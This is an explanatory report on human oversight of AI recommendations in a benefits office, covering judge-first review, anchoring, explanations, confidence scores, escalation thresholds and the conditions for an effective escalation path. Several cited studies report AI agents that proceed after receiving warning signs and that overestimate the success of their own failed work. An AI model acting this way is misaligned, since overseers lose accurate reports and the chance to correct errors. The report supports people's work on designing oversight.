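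Newer evidence doesn't favour having reviewers judge a case before seeing the AI's analysis either. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Doctors who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%, but the 3-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did better by about 9 percentage points.

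*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies, which found that teams did better when clinicians considered the case and the AI's output together. This may partly reflect the accuracy of the AI systems, since clinicians who defer to an AI more accurate than they are will score higher on average even if they catch none of its errors.

### Physicians with a failing AI

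*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested judge-first review with an AI that was breaking down. Forty-eight physicians, counting 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The AI's recommendations were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, saw each recommendation before hearing the recording. The other half classified each recording first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

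The physicians' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the judge-first group scored 52% and the AI-first group 65%, although the researchers had expected the judge-first group to resist the bad advice better. The judge-first group's initial answers hadn't become less accurate, so these physicians were giving up correct answers after seeing the AI's. Only 6 of the 48 physicians mentioned the AI's decline without prompting, and 18 reported it when asked directly about changes in the system.

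The researchers had told both groups that the AI was 96% accurate, so deferring to it was reasonable, as it was for the misinformed workers in the study by Rastogi and colleagues. This helps explain why both groups followed the AI too often, but since they had the same information, it doesn't explain why the judge-first group did worse.

Disagreements with the AI may have been more discouraging for physicians who judged first. As the AI got worse, it contradicted more of the answers these physicians had just recorded. Their confidence in their initial answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, even though those answers were as accurate as before. Physicians who saw the recommendation first may not have formed a separate answer for the AI to contradict. Schlicker and colleagues treat their findings on confidence as exploratory, so this is only a plausible explanation.

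Fatigue and mismatched pictures are weaker explanations. The judge-first group classified every recording twice, and the worst block always came last, but tired physicians would probably also have made more mistakes in their initial answers. In the last block, the researchers deliberately paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction. They can't separate the effect of this mismatch from that of the wrong recommendations, though it didn't noticeably reduce the accuracy of the initial answers. Inexperience is also an unlikely cause, because the results didn't depend on the physicians' experience.

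The gap may also be partly due to chance. It was 12.5 percentage points, but each group had only 24 people, and the published averages and spreads imply a margin of error of about ±14 points for the last block alone. A test across all four blocks found that the groups responded differently to the AI's decline (p = 0.037), but their accuracy over the whole trial was about the same. The trial is weak evidence that judge-first review does harm, but it is a good reason not to rely on judge-first review to protect against a failing AI.

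Judge-first review could still help the organisation notice an AI failure that its reviewers miss. If physicians working alone are right 80% of the time, their initial answers will differ from a 90%-accurate AI's in about 26% of cases. If the AI is always wrong, that rises to 80%. A benefits office that recorded initial decisions could watch for a similar rise in disagreement after a software update. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers share responsibility for detecting malfunctions, since they can monitor patterns across many cases.

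### Whether reviewers cling to their first answer

The physicians gave up their own answers too easily, but judging before seeing the AI's answer could also make people defend an answer because they have committed to it. The veterinary radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. The published accuracy figures imply that the AI was right in about two thirds of these conflicts, so the radiologists would have done better if they had accepted the AI's answer more often.

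Judging first wasn't the main cause of this reluctance. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start still disagreed with it on 9% of findings, compared with 11% for those who judged first. Most of them seem to have trusted their own reading more.

*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) reports a direct test of whether people stick to their own first judgement. The team asked 108 researchers to review a fake scientific paper. For half of them, an animated chart froze on its first frame, which made the paper's main result look weak. After these reviewers scored the paper, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and let them revise their scores. The other half saw the working chart from the start.

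The first group's average score rose from 5.5 to 5.9 out of 10, close to the 6.0 from reviewers who had seen the working chart from the start. The first group's revised average on a separate score for the paper's evidence was slightly higher than the other group's. Liu and colleagues therefore found no sign that reviewers were anchored to their first scores. However, the frozen chart had lowered the overall score by only about half a point, so the study could have missed a modest anchoring effect.

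Reviewers at real conferences seem to revise their scores less often than the people in the experiment did. At NeurIPS 2016, a large AI conference, reviewers changed the score in only 9.8% of reviews after the authors replied. Authors' replies are often arguable, whereas the people in the experiment saw a new fact that clearly mattered, and they could blame the original mistake on a technical fault.

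If a benefits reviewer writes down 95 euros and the AI then shows only "140 euros", the reviewer sees a conflicting answer without any new evidence. The reviewer would have a better reason to reconsider if the AI also pointed to the payslip or rule behind its figure. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI listed where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor and criticised each possible diagnosis. After reading this, doctors in the judge-first group scored higher on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lower in 12.

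That trial also found that an AI can anchor on a person's answer, even when instructed to ignore it. In a sample of cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI answered first. A benefits office that uses judge-first review should therefore generate and store the AI's recommendation before the system receives the reviewer's decision.

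### The time it takes

The veterinary radiologists who judged each case before seeing the AI's answer took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI's answer first, a difference that could be chance. But they were taking part in a study and presumably read every case. Judging first would add much more time for a benefits reviewer who currently approves some claims after a glance.

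Re-judging every decision can also discourage reviewers. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer, which left about 15 seconds for each, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as focusing on borderline grades, where their judgement made more difference.

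Schlicker and colleagues suggest that assessing cases independently may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that people working with AI get disappointing results on average because their learning gets too little attention. The benefits office could use the recorded first decisions to show reviewers which types of claim they get wrong on their own.

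A less time-consuming procedure is to delay each recommendation. A 30-second wait would add about 8 hours of work a week if the office handles 1,000 claims, but reviewers might spend the wait looking at another screen. Showing the recommendation only on request adds almost no work, and suits a skilled reviewer who wants help only with difficult claims. A reviewer under pressure can defeat this procedure by asking immediately, although the office could check whether reviewers open the file before they ask.

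### Explanations and sources

An explanation is supposed to help the reviewer notice faulty reasoning. But the reviewer sees it together with the recommendation, so it doesn't prevent anchoring and may even make a wrong answer more convincing. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people who answered difficult questions with the help of a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

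| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, which is probably why participants with no extra help agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers.

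Sources can help only if they are accurate and people use them. In this experiment they were real and mostly reliable, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source found the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. More careful people may be more likely to click, which could explain some of that difference. For the benefits office, the equivalent would be the relevant payslip, opened at the right line, next to the text of the rule.

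Participants also agreed with fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself: 70%, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Contradictions can alert a reviewer to a mistake, so an office shouldn't have its AI system remove them to make explanations read better.

Some explanations do reduce overreliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people rely less on wrong answers when the explanation makes the answers much easier to check. The underlying idea, according to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), is that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of accepting a mistake. For example, a benefits reviewer who is told only "Income exceeds the limit" has to redo the whole sum, but can check "March pay of 1,900 euros, including 300 of back pay" against the payslip in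 seconds.

Even a well-chosen format may not be enough to keep reviewers' judgement independent. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers made tutoring decisions with AI suggestions in several formats, including written reasoning and highlighted passages. Wrong suggestions misled people in every format. When people saw only the AI's answer, tutors were wrong on 66% of the questions the AI got wrong, and online workers on 76%.

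### Confidence scores and competing answers

Confidence scores are meant to help reviewers see when to be more careful. This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that recommendations with a score of 80% are right about 80% of the time. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on house prices in which confidence scores helped people match their trust to the AI's accuracy. But in the experiment with meals, people who also saw a score when the AI was unsure did no better than those who saw only the explanation.

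How the office displays the score matters too. The veterinary system showed its confidence in every finding, but added a red flag once the figure reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 20% of findings just below this threshold and 48% of those just above it. Some of this gap reflected real differences between the findings, because radiologists who made their own judgement first, and rarely changed it afterwards, also reported 25% below the threshold and 40% above it. The rest suggests that the flag made a small difference in confidence look like a clear answer. A benefits system that labels claims "refuse" above some threshold could have the same effect.

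Another option is to show several possible answers. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, produces a set of answers designed to include the right one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. The set is usually short when the AI is confident and longer when it isn't. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports a randomised trial with three classification tasks. People were more accurate with these sets than with fixed-length lists, though not always faster.

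For a benefit claim, the AI might show a set of two possible amounts, 140 euros if a bonus doesn't count as income and 95 euros if it does. The reviewer then knows which rule to look up and has no single figure to anchor on. But if the right amount is 120 euros, a reviewer choosing between the two may not consider it. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that there is no well-defined best way for a person to use such a set, so reviewers may need guidance on when to look beyond it.

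### Reasons for agreeing

Kovrr proposes requiring a reason for every acceptance to discourage automatic approval, but a reviewer can write "I agree with the assessment" without examining the case. Lumbroso proposes a stricter rule, that every important choice should come with a statement of what would have changed it. A reviewer might write, "I accept the refusal because the 300 euros was regular pay. I would have overturned it if the money had been back pay." A second official could then check that reason against the payslip.

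Lumbroso illustrates the rule with examples from software projects but does not present them as controlled evidence. *First Impressions* cites a more direct test, in which combining explanations with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and reduce performance.

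If each reason takes a minute to write, the reasons for 1,000 claims a week take almost 17 hours. The office would probably get better reasons if it asked for them only on refusals and a random sample of grants.

### Two reviewers and a third

In double review, two people decide the same claim without seeing each other's answer, and a third settles any disagreement. This is meant to catch individual lapses, such as a skipped page. Suppose every reviewer performs like Maria, who catches 60% of the AI's errors and overturns 2% of its correct recommendations, and makes mistakes independently of the others. Their combined accuracy depends on how the office combines their answers.

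| Rule, per 1,000 claims | Errors missed | Correct recommendations overturned | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| Two reviewers, either can override | 8 | 38 | 46 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Two reviewers, with a third to settle disputes | 18 | 1 | 19 |

Adding a third person halves the number of wrong decisions, but mostly by preventing mistaken overrides. The team still misses 18 of the AI's 50 errors, barely fewer than Maria misses alone. The third person handles only about 61 disputes, so they can spend longer on each. If they settle nine in ten correctly, about 15 wrong decisions remain.

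In practice, reviewers' mistakes are rarely independent. If 15 of the 50 errors can't be spotted from the file, two reviewers who each catch 30 will together miss about 16, rather than the 8 expected if their mistakes were independent. Seeing the same AI recommendation can also lead both reviewers to the same wrong answer. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start agreed with each other more than the judge-first group did (0.55 versus 0.49 on a standard measure of agreement beyond chance). An office could mistake this extra agreement for confirmation that a decision is right.

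A cheaper version uses the AI as one of the two reviewers. A person decides each claim without seeing the AI's recommendation, and a third party reviews only the claims on which they disagree. If the person is right on 90% of claims and the AI on 95%, with independent errors, about 140 of 1,000 claims go to the third party. If the third party decides 90% of those correctly, the office makes about 19 wrong decisions, the same number as the table shows for three human reviewers. The third party should see both answers without knowing which came from the AI, so that the source doesn't influence the decision.

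### Choosing a procedure for each type of claim

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer makes sense only when they could decide the case alone. A reviewer who doesn't know the rules for self-employed income will record a guess and have little basis for defending it when the AI disagrees. Seeing several competing answers can show this reviewer where the difficulty lies, but won't teach them how to resolve it. They need a clear link to the rule and the evidence, or a colleague who knows the subject.

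The number of claims limits how often the office can use judge-first review. If deciding a claim from scratch takes 20 minutes, deciding all 1,000 claims each week this way takes 333 hours, or about 33 hours for each of ten reviewers. The AI would then save almost no time. For routine claims, the office would do better to show the recommendation immediately, with links to the payslips and rules, and use judge-first review for a small random sample. It would still need seeded cases to find out whether reviewers open the links.

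Higher stakes justify slower procedures. Before stopping someone's only income or accusing them of fraud, the office could have two people decide separately, at least one without seeing the AI's answer. Forty such cases a week would take about 27 hours, plus the time for disputes. For the many refusals with intermediate stakes, a reviewer could record the key facts, such as monthly income and household size, before seeing the AI's amount. This takes less time than a full decision and still makes the reviewer open the file, although none of these trials tested it.

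The office can compare procedures by assigning seeded cases to them at random. To detect a rise from 60% to 75% in the share of errors caught, it would need about 150 seeded cases for each procedure. At five cases a week, comparing two procedures would take more than a year, so offices that use the same AI system would learn faster by pooling their results.

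## Deciding which cases to escalate

A benefits office can't send every claim to its most senior officials, so it needs a way to choose which ones to escalate. Escalation takes senior staff time and makes the claimant wait, and it helps only if the person who receives the case has the time and power to change the decision. Whether escalating a claim is worthwhile depends on how likely the AI's recommendation is to be wrong, how much harm the error would do, and how likely a senior reviewer is to notice it.

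### Four kinds of trigger

**Fixed rules** escalate every claim with a certain feature, however confident the AI is. The office might choose payments above €5,000, claimants who are homeless or seriously ill, and decisions that are hard to reverse, such as stopping the benefit that covers someone's rent. Such rules are easy to explain and check, but most of the claims they select are probably fine, and a reviewer can avoid the extra step by awarding €4,990.

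An office shouldn't count on an AI system to be more careful when more is at stake. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models as agents on pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should have carried out one task in each pair, but the other had a flaw that should have made it refuse or ask. Agents correctly held back on 58.5% of the flawed tasks that involved changing something, such as deleting a file, and on 61.8% of those that only asked for information.

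**Model uncertainty** triggers escalation when the AI's confidence is low or the evidence conflicts. The EDPS also gives undocumented hardship as an example of a circumstance that a welfare system should pass to a person. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes a policy of this kind for software that writes medication instructions for patients. A person must review the text if it contradicts the dose on record, omits a safety warning or is too hard to read. The system logs which check led to the review, and supervisors monitor the escalation rate for changes. Jerry and colleagues built the system but report no user tests.

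**Reviewer doubt or disagreement** means that a reviewer is unsure or that two reviewers reach different answers. An office could also compare the answers of several AI systems, which is cheaper, but agreement between them may be weak evidence that they are right. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models predicted whether attempts at 100 programming tasks would succeed. All three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right, probably because all three models were too optimistic.

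**A request from the person affected** can bring in facts that neither the AI nor the reviewer had. It can also get a case escalated when both were confident in the wrong answer. The EDPS says people need an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision. But claimants who write easily or have an adviser are more likely to object, and those who are overpaid have little reason to.

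### When escalation is worth its cost

Suppose a recommendation will take effect unless a senior reviewer changes it. Let p be the chance that it is wrong, d the senior reviewer's detection rate, L the loss from an error and c the cost of the review. Escalation prevents an error with probability p·d, so on average it saves p·d·L. If the senior reviewer never overturns a correct recommendation, the office should escalate when

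p·d·L > c

Suppose an error costs €2,000, including the harm to the claimant, and a senior review costs €20. If the senior reviewer catches 60% of errors, escalation is worthwhile when the probability of an error is above 1.7%. If the senior reviewer catches only 22%, that probability has to be above 4.5%.

Fixed rules mostly select claims with a large L, and the other triggers select claims with a large p. An office whose senior staff can handle only 100 claims a week should send them the 100 with the highest p·d·L.

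The thresholds are so low that following the rule can mean escalating almost everything. The average recommendation has a 5% chance of being wrong. Even after Maria, the reviewer from the earlier examples, accepts a recommendation, the chance is about 2.1%, above the 1.7% threshold. However, she has already caught the easier errors, so a senior colleague would probably find fewer than 60% of the ones she missed.

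The rule also ignores the correct recommendations that senior reviewers overturn. Let f be their wrong-override rate and M the loss from each wrong override. The office should then escalate when

p·d·L − (1−p)·f·M > c

which is the same as

p > (c + f·M) ÷ (d·L + f·M)

The table shows the effect if a wrong override also costs €2,000.

| Senior reviewer | Threshold without wrong overrides | Threshold with wrong overrides |
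|---|---|---|
| Catches 60% of errors, overturns 2% of correct recommendations | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Catches 22% of errors, overturns 4% of correct recommendations | 4.5% | 19.2% |

Escalating an average claim to the better senior reviewer prevents €60 in errors but adds €38 in wrong overrides and €20 in staff time, for a net gain of €2. Escalating it to the worse one loses €74, mostly through new mistakes.

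If wrongly overturning a refusal costs the office only €200, because it can recover most of the money, the better reviewer's threshold falls to 2.0%. The office could therefore reasonably escalate refusals more readily than grants.

### Models that decline or hand over cases

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) addressed a similar problem. It gave the best rule for a pattern-recognition system with a *reject option*, which lets it decline to classify a case. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining, the system should answer only when its best answer has a probability above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question with c = 0.2. The system answers yes when the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no when it is below 20%, and declines in between. Probabilities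 of 88% and 96% therefore lead to the same answer. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the penalty for declining can vary from case to case.

In the benefits office, a review costs €20 and an error costs €2,000, so c, the ratio of the two, is 0.01. If the senior reviewer catches every error and makes none, the office's cost rule is to let the AI's answer stand only if it is more than 99% likely to be right. If the senior reviewer catches only 60% of errors, the required probability falls to 98.3%.

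*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to decline a case. The case may be ambiguous, meaning that the evidence fits more than one answer, as when a payment could be either a bonus or back pay. Or it may be novel, meaning that it is unlike anything in the training data, as with a payslip in an unfamiliar foreign format. A model's confidence can be high even on a novel case, so the office may need a separate filter that compares each claim with the training data. Developers can add this filter to an existing system without retraining it.

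*Selective prediction* is about the trade-off between how many cases a model answers and how often those answers are wrong. Suppose the office escalates the 200 claims with the lowest confidence scores. If these contain 35 of the 50 errors, the error rate among the remaining 800 is 1.9%. If the scores are uninformative, the 200 claims contain only about 10 errors, and the error rate among the rest is still 5%. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes a common graph of this trade-off, which plots the error rate against the share of cases the model declines. The office could draw one from past claims to see when escalating more of them stops helping.

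A selective model escalates cases based only on its own chance of being right. In *learning to defer*, developers also train it on people's decisions, so that it hands over the cases people handle better than it does. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time on self-employed claims and on claims involving foreign pensions. If officials are right on 95% of the self-employed claims but only 70% of the pension claims, the model should hand over the self-employed claims and keep the pension claims.

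A model trained this way depends on the officials it learned from. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) notes that its analysis assumes that the training data include the experts' answers and that conditions stay the same. If the official who understands self-employed income retires, the model may keep sending those claims to someone who doesn't understand it. The paper also warns that error rates may differ between groups of people and that responsibility may be unclear when a model and a person share a decision.

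### Calibration

The cost rule needs an estimate of p, and the obvious source is the AI's confidence, provided that it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) found that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each type of answer. Small errors matter a lot at the high confidence levels the office needs. If the AI reports 99% confidence but is right 94% of the time, p is 6% instead of 1%, and the office will fail to escalate many claims that it should.

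Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful trigger. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. In the benefits office, every claim would then score 95%, so any threshold would escalate either all of the claims or none. The office also needs *discrimination*, meaning that wrong recommendations tend to get lower scores than correct ones.

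### How well stated confidence predicts errors

A language model can state how confident it is if the user asks. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In the hardest version of one task, guessing a person's age at death to within a year, average confidence was 34.2% and the actual chance of being right was 9.6%. Models designed to reason at length were much better calibrated on this task than ordinary chat models.

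ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, scored 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% each time scores 0.1875 on average. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 did worse than guessing, and the worst, at 0.367, was a recent small model from Google.

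The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so the office couldn't use it alone to choose a system. An AI that was right on 95% of claims and gave every claim a confidence score of 95% would have a Brier score of 0.0475. That is better than the score of any model in the test, but the AI's identical confidence scores would be useless for picking claims to escalate.

Newer models still give many wrong answers when they could decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalise declining. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67, which implies wrong answers to about 12% of the questions. It answered wrongly, rather than declining, on more than half of the questions it didn't get right. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon, that share was only 4%.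 A model can achieve a low share by declining often, and a very small model had the third-lowest share, at 8%, so an office should consider this figure together with accuracy.

A model's internal signals may also indicate its accuracy better than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models contain well-calibrated signals of accuracy, which are almost unrelated to the internal signals behind their stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the accuracy signal improved calibration four- to sevenfold. This adjustment requires access to the model's internal workings, which an office that buys its AI as an online service usually doesn't have.

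### Whether models escalate at the right time

A model with good confidence estimates can still escalate too much or too little. In *Act or Escalate*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models tasks such as predicting loan approvals and spotting toxic comments. Each model was given a hint and told how accurate such hints were. It then made a prediction and chose whether to act on that prediction or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated about half the time when the hint was 53% accurate, and GPT-5-nano escalated about as often when the hint was 91% accurate. Both are OpenAI models, so even switching to a different size of model from the same company could sharply change an office's escalation rate.

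When the models got no hint, their behaviour implied that they overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the comparisons. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with an implied accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But its implied accuracy was as much as 38 points too low on some loan cases and 27 points too high on some comments.

Telling the models that an error cost four times as much as escalating helped most when they also reasoned longer. GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices between acting and escalating rose from 65% to 87%. The researchers also trained a small model to work through the cost calculation explicitly. It made almost no mistakes when given the hint's accuracy, but its share of correct choices fell to about 84% without it, because the training had taught it to use that figure but not to estimate it.

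The same difficulty arises when a model escalates to a stronger model instead of a person. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes that the weaker model keep updating its estimate of whether it will succeed and hand the task over when doing so is likely to be worthwhile. The paper's mathematical analysis and simulations show that the benefit depends on how well calibrated the estimate is.

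Agents also have to notice, partway through a task, that they lack information. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each task and let agents ask a simulated colleague for them. On database tasks, four leading models succeeded 86–91% of the time with full information, but only 5–39% when they had to decide what to ask. Even the best model on these tasks obtained only 61% of the missing facts. The test is also strict, because missing one fact means failing the task. An agent with that 61% rate would find all of four facts only about 14% of the time in a single attempt. Training a smaller model to ask better questions improved both its questions and its results.

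In *AgentAbstain*, the best model handled both tasks in a pair correctly 59.5% of the time, while acting at random would score at most 25%. Conflicting evidence, which is common in benefit claims, was the hardest category, averaging 28%. In some tasks, the warning sign appeared only after the agent had started work, and in 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent had received the warning and carried on.

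Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

### Errors the AI is confident about

An escalation trigger based on the AI's confidence misses any claim the AI is confidently wrong about. Kaddour and colleagues found that such errors were common among coding agents. After a model attempted each task, a second agent built on the same model examined the result and estimated the chance that it was correct.

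| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Across all the ways the researchers asked for estimates, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, so an organisation that escalated only work with an estimate below 70% would have missed most of the failures. The estimates in the table were also barely higher for successes than for failures. For a randomly chosen success and failure, the success got the higher estimate only 51–58% of the time, depending on the model, where chance would give 50%.

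Rescaling GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates removed almost all of the calibration error, but it couldn't improve their ranking of good and bad work. When the second agent was told to look for bugs, 45% of failed tasks received estimates of at least 70%, down from 72%. With GPT-5.2-Codex, this instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad work about equally, so the agent got no better at recognising failures. With the other two models, estimates fell more for bad work, but that difference could be due to chance.

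These were difficult tasks that the models usually failed, and newer models may do better. An AI that is right on 95% of benefit claims would probably be less overconfident on average, but it could still be sure of many of its errors. Suppose the office's 1,000 weekly claims look like this:

| AI's confidence | Claims | Wrong recommendations | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80% | 100 | 20 | 20% |
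| 80–95% | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| Above 95% | 700 | 18 | 2.6% |

If the office escalates every claim with a confidence score up to 95%, senior reviewers see 300 claims and have a chance to catch 32 errors. The other 18 errors go only to an ordinary reviewer, who has little reason to doubt a recommendation with a high score. Escalating claims under fixed rules or at claimants' request may catch some of them, because neither depends on the AI's confidence.

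The office's records would make this trigger look better than it is. They would show that about one in nine escalated claims contained an error, but would include little about errors in the rest, because nobody checked those claims as closely. A manager might conclude that the AI is reliable whenever its confidence is above 95%.

### Checking claims that nobody escalated

To find out which errors its escalation triggers miss, the office has to put a random sample of unescalated claims through a blind second review. If staff choose claims that look doubtful instead, they will probably miss the same errors the triggers do, those made with high confidence.

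The right sample size depends on what the office wants to know. If it only wants to know whether a problem exists, it can use the rule of thumb from the seeded cases. When a share q of the recommendations is wrong, a sample of about 3 ÷ q claims has a 95% chance of including at least one error. That is about 115 claims for an error rate of 2.6%, and 600 for a fault that affects one claim in 200.

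Estimating the error rate takes a larger sample, and the office can calculate its size with the same formula as for seeded cases. The office has to guess the error rate first, since it doesn't know it in advance. If it guesses 2.6%, it needs about 430 claims for a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points, 970 for 1 point and 3,900 for half a point. The total number of claims hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it. Reviewing a fixed share, such as 10% of all claims, can therefore give a large office more claims than it needs and a small office too few for a useful estimate.

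The cost rule can help the office choose the margin. Suppose it checks 430 unescalated claims and finds 11 errors. The true error rate is probably between about 1.3% and 4.6%. This whole range is below 4.8%, the threshold for the better senior reviewer when wrong overrides are counted, so escalating the whole group would not be worthwhile. If the threshold were 4%, the office would need a larger sample to be sure. Checking the 430 claims would cost €8,600 at €20 each and take ten weeks at 43 claims a week.

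The official who checks the sample also misses some errors. If the official finds only 60% of them, a sample with 11 errors will appear to have about 7, and the claims will look safer than they are. The office can correct for this by dividing the number found by the detection rate, which it can estimate from seeded cases.

The office can also check the most confident recommendations separately. If the AI's confidence is calibrated, 300 recommendations with a score of 99% should contain about 3 errors. If the official finds 18, the error rate is about 6%, and the office should escalate this group too until the supplier fixes the problem. If most of the errors involve back pay, the office can add a fixed rule that escalates every such claim, however confident the AI is.

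## What makes an escalation path adequate

Escalating the right claims helps only if the person who receives them can correct the mistake. Suppose Maria, the reviewer from the earlier examples, gets a recommendation to refuse a claim because the claimant's income was 300 euros over the limit. She suspects the excess is back pay, which the rules disregard, but the payslip is unclear and the claimant's rent is due on Friday. She passes the claim to a senior official. Whether this helps depends on what the official can see and do, how many other claims are waiting, and whether the refusal letter goes out in the meantime.

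Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions for a person to oversee an AI system effectively. The person needs *causal power*, the ability to make a real difference to what happens, and *epistemic access*, enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what to do about it. They also need *self-control*, the ability to stay attentive and carry out a decision, which an exhausted official may lack, and *fitting intentions*, meaning that they want to prevent the harm. Sterz and colleagues reached these conditions by argument, not experiment. They deliberately left open how much of each is enough, because that depends on the setting, such as a factory robot or an admissions office.

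All four conditions describe a person, but an escalation path also needs rules for what happens to the claim while it waits and after the decision. Together, these conditions and rules give eight tests for the benefits office.

| Test | What the office should ask |
|---|---|
| Power | Can the senior official change the decision and stop the letter? |
| Evidence | Can the official open the payslips, or only the AI's summary? |
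| Competence | Do test results show that the official catches errors? |
| Time | Can the team keep up with the claims it receives? |
| Independence | Does the official have any stake in the first decision? |
| Protection | Can a reviewer escalate a claim without suffering for it? |
| Holding state | What happens to the claimant's money meanwhile? |
| Feedback | Do the people who run the AI system hear the result? |

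### Power and evidence

Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence. Their examples are a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default. In the benefits office, a button marked "refer to senior official" would be a pseudo-option if pressing it added a note to the file but the refusal letter still went out on schedule.

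The authority to correct a single claim may also not be enough. If the AI has started treating all back pay as income, correcting Maria's claim doesn't help the other claimants. Someone on the path has to be able to suspend the AI's recommendations for that type of claim the same day, without waiting for the supplier to agree.

The EDPS says it is a common mistake to assume that people who oversee automated decisions have real authority over them. They may hold back because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to be right or feel unqualified to challenge it. An office can check whether the authority is real by looking up the last few times a senior official reversed a decision against a manager's wishes. If it finds none, the authority described in the job description may not exist in practice.

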